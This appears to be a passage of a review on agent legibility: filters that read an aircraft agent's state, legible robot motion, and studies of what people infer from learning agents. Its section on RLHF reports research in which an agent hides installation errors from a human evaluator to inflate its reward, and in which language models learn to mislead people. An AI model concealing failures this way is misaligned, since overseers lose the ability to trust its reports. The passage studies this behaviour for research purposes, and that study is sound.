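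However, the policy that is easiest to read from the commands may not be the easiest to read by watching the aircraft through binoculars. Suppose that one policy's expected pseudocontrol is 3 when the aircraft is near the target and 6 when it is far away, while another's is 0 when near and 0.3 when far. The filter can distinguish near from far with a single command under the first policy, but needs several under the second. An observer who can read the bank angle only to within a degree would miss the first policy's difference of 0.15 degrees, but could see the second's difference of almost 9 degrees.

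Observability can show that some part of the state is impossible for any observer to recover, but it doesn't show that a particular observer will recover the rest.

### Can people read a readable agent?

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird expect people to struggle to understand agents whose policies aren't observable, and hope that observable policies will help people and machines work together. They cite research suggesting that human cognition has abilities like a Kalman filter's, but don't expect people to follow the equations of the paper's filter. They ran no experiments with people and acknowledge that their work doesn't fully address coordination with humans.

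The aircraft's path barely changes, which is a reason to doubt that people can read the agent. A filter can add up small differences across hundreds of commands, but a person watching from the ground may not notice them. Research on legible robots has mostly exaggerated the robot's movements instead.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's research on legible robot arms led to a score for whole movements, which *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) also uses. It averages the observer's belief in the true goal over the movement:

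legibility = sum over t of [f(t) × P(true goal | path up to t)] ÷ sum over t of f(t)

The weight f(t) is larger early on, so an early clue counts for more. Suppose there are four checkpoints with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On a direct path, the observer's belief in the true goal is 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, for a score of 0.64. On a curved path that leans away from the other object, the belief is 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, for a score of 0.77. Dragan and colleagues also subtract a penalty for length, which keeps the robot from making ever longer detours.

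In a 2015 experiment by Dragan and colleagues, people had to act on their own prediction of a robot's goal. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, they found a legible robot easier to interpret, worked with it more fluently and felt a greater sense of collaboration. They also preferred legible movements to the most efficient ones and to ones that only avoided obstacles. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several other studies in which legible motion conveyed intent better, and some in which it improved people's comfort, trust or sense of safety. Comfort, trust and a sense of safety are weaker evidence that people can read a robot, because a person can trust it and still be wrong about where it is going.

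Scoring a robot's movements with the formula that generated them shows little about how well people can read them. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) replaces the formula's calculated belief about the robot's goal with people's guesses. Online participants watched the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a robot's movement and guessed which of three objects it would reach for. For example, if 60 out of 100 viewers guess correctly after a quarter of the movement, the belief in the correct object at that point is 0.6. The movements didn't come from any one legibility formula, so researchers can use the same guesses to compare several formulas.

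A viewer's position also affects what they can tell. From directly behind the robot, two objects may look far apart, while from the side one may hide the other. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes an earlier method that projects the movement and the possible goals onto the plane the observer sees, then calculates legibility there. In *Legibot* (2024), a service robot plans its path for one target observer while a second person watches from elsewhere. To compare this planner with an ordinary one, the researchers showed 132 online participants videos filmed from both positions.

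People may also need to know something other than the robot's destination. Someone walking towards a robot in a hallway mainly needs to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that make their goal clear with robots that make their passing side clear, and adds a version that adapts to the person's reaction. The researchers looked at how smoothly people walked and how competent and comfortable they found the robot. As the title states, the effect of legible motion depended on what the robot revealed and on the person's distraction, a factor that doesn't apply to the aircraft's filter.

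### What people infer when they watch an agent learn

Legible robots usually carry out a finished plan, but Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn*, studied what people infer from an agent that is still learning. They first interviewed nine people, who thought aloud while watching a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake, and sorted the comments into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

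In the second study, 34 online participants watched a cleaning robot learn to move around a room without breaking furniture and a robot arm learn to push a box of medication across a table. Each participant saw three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late training. The researchers collected 816 answers about the four themes and divided them into 1,105 statements.

The participants judged the robots' progress well. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose from clip to clip. They rated the cleaning robot as further ahead early on and the arm as further ahead later, which matched the robots' actual rewards.

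Their explanations were less reliable. An observer in the interviews thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Others described the agents as realising, remembering and reasoning. Participants in the second study mentioned machine-learning mechanisms in only eight cases. Hilpert and colleagues warn that people may project human ways of thinking onto the robot and then teach it badly.

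In terms of Bayes' rule, these people based their model of the agent's policy on human behaviour. This can work well for an agent that pursues its goal sensibly, but an agent exploring at random will mislead anyone who assumes its moves are deliberate. The study can't show how often this happened, because the researchers checked only the progress ratings against the truth. They didn't ask participants to estimate a position or a private card, and neither robot had been trained to be readable.

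### Rewarding the truth or a good impression

A monitor may also help to train the agent, for instance by rating its behaviour, and the agent may then learn to mislead the monitor. The estimator reward avoids this risk because an aircraft that misleads the filter loses reward. But the training program can check estimates only of variables that the designer can record. A simulator stores the aircraft's position, a player's cards or a goal that the designer assigned, but not what a trained agent is trying to do.

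Designers often ask people to judge behaviour that they can't specify in a formula. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of examples, a program infers a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the person sees only part of what the agent did. The agent then maximises

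apparent return = average, over the evaluator's belief about what happened, of the true return

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose that a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, hiding the error costs 1 more, and not trying is worth 0. A blank log could mean that the agent didn't try or that it hid a failure:

| What the agent did | Log | True value | Apparent value if a blank log suggests a hidden failure with probability 0.1 | Apparent value if the probability is 0.9 |
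|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and showed the error | Error | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Failed and hid the error | Blank | −6 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Didn't try | Blank | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

The trusting evaluator rewards the agent for hiding failures. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The evaluator overestimates the agent's results more than it would overestimate those of the best policy, so the agent's apparent return is higher.

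The suspicious evaluator creates the opposite problem. Suppose an installation has a 10% chance of success and success is worth 5. Trying is worth −4 on average, so the agent shouldn't try. But this evaluator values a blank log at −5.4, so the agent gets a higher score by making an attempt that will probably fail. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimates even though this lowers its true return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

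They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximises apparent return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise apparent return. Emmons and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024, by Wen and others and by Williams and others, in which language models learned to mislead people when trained on human feedback.

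The estimator reward removes the incentive for deceptive inflation as long as the training data record the truth, but it still allows something like overjustification, because the agent can sacrifice task reward to give the filter information about its hidden state.

Lang and colleagues point out that the gap between apparent and true return disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows both the dynamics and the agent's exact policy. They consider this unrealistic for a person, but Enriquez Fernandez and Bird assume it about their filter.

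A more practical remedy is to model the evaluator's limited view when inferring the reward. This approach produced the best policy in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were consistent with several rewards, and the agent still hid errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when the choices do determine the reward, small mistakes in the model of the evaluator's belief cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward.

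### When a helpful agent hides information

Emmons and colleagues show that a monitor can't treat all concealment as a sign of bad intentions. They study *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The assistant *interferes with observations* if it chooses an action that tells the person less than another action with the same immediate effects would. They found that even an ideal assistant may do this, for different reasons:

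- The assistant may know something it can't say. Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. It can help by removing the incompatible versions from the list.
- The assistant may want to learn what the person prefers. If the only computers available differ in a minor feature, it can make the choice look like one between two major types and remember the answer for later.
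- The person may make fewer mistakes with less detail. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The person chooses imperfectly, and makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With a full manual, the person earns 3.86 on average. With a summary that shows only which setting is better, the options seem to be worth 4 and 0, and the average rises to 3.93.

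Removing versions from the list looks like interference if the person considers that action alone. But a person who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies for the person and the assistant in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this wider sense. The result assumes that the person responds optimally, and the people in the second and third examples don't.

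The wider definition also covers ordinary physical actions. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the person reveals this without changing anything else, so not trying it counts as interference. An agent trained with an estimator reward has an incentive to try the handle if the door's state is one of the variables being estimated.

In a simulation, a person chose one of five products. Each product had one quality the person could see and another the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products. When it had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward over 30,000 trials. The more qualities it could see, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant making the choice itself. A monitor that counted hidden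 products would therefore have found the most interference when the person most needed help.

### Unwanted observers

Readable actions can also inform an opponent. With a negative β, Strouse and colleagues' agent hides its goal from someone who knows how it behaves under each goal. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) considers an opponent who doesn't know the policy and tries to learn it by watching. The agent must reach a target with at least a given probability while revealing as little as possible about its policy.

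The opponent records where the agent goes from each watched state and estimates the probabilities. The information that one move from state s gives is

transition information = 1 ÷ (sum over next states q of P(q | s) × [1 − P(q | s)])

This measure is based on Fisher information. If the agent is equally likely to move to either of two next states, one move gives 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or 2 units of information. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives about 5.6 units. If the agent always makes the same move, the information is infinite, because under this measure one observation is enough to determine the probabilities.

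The agent minimises the total over the moves it expects to make in watched states, so it must balance acting randomly against being watched for longer. In a small example, it chooses between ending its trip at once and continuing to a second watched state. Choosing each with probability 0.5 gives a total of 3 units. Under the best policy, the agent continues with probability of about 0.38, which lowers the total to about 2.88.

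Karabag and colleagues tested the method on four grids of 20 × 20 cells connected by bridges. When every cell was watched, the agent gave away 152 units in about 82 observed moves. When there were hidden areas, it used some of them, but the total fell only to 146. The agent also kept leaving each grid by the same bridge, which an opponent could easily predict. Adding a penalty for this made it vary its exits, but raised the total to 180 and the observed moves to 98.

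Acting as randomly as possible isn't a good alternative. In another test, on an 11 × 11 grid, agents trained to take unpredictable paths spent longer in the watched cells. Each move was less informative, but the opponent saw so many that it could estimate the agents' policies well.

Karabag and colleagues' agent hides its policy. The aircraft's training reveals its state to someone who already has the policy. A designer may want both, so that only a partner can read the agent. The teams that signal by convention do this by accident, since partners from other training runs can't follow their codes. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* cites 2020 work by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati on plans that both inform a friend and mislead an enemy. In that work, the two observers can receive different observations of the same plan.

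In the aircraft task, symmetry lets the designer favour a partner over a stranger even if both see the same commands. Suppose a policy reveals the compass bearing by banking slightly more steeply on one side of the orbit. The designer can rotate the policy by a secret angle, so that the steeper side faces north on one flight and south-west on another. If the corners of the training area don't matter, every rotated policy earns the same task reward. A partner who knows the angle can recover the bearing, but a stranger who has only the unrotated policy can't. This follows from the symmetry, but Enriquez Fernandez and Bird didn't test it.

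A stranger who saw the aircraft's position once could work out the secret angle, so the operator would have to change it for each flight. Someone who tracked the aircraft by radar for long enough could record its positions and bank angles, train a copy of the policy, and use the copy later when the aircraft was out of sight. The estimator reward does not prevent this.

If a fleet shares one policy, an opponent who obtains one aircraft's copy can read all the others. Retraining the fleet makes the stolen copy less accurate but may not make it useless. With the shift of 0.12 in the opening example, an opponent with the old copy would still locate the aircraft to within about 20 m.
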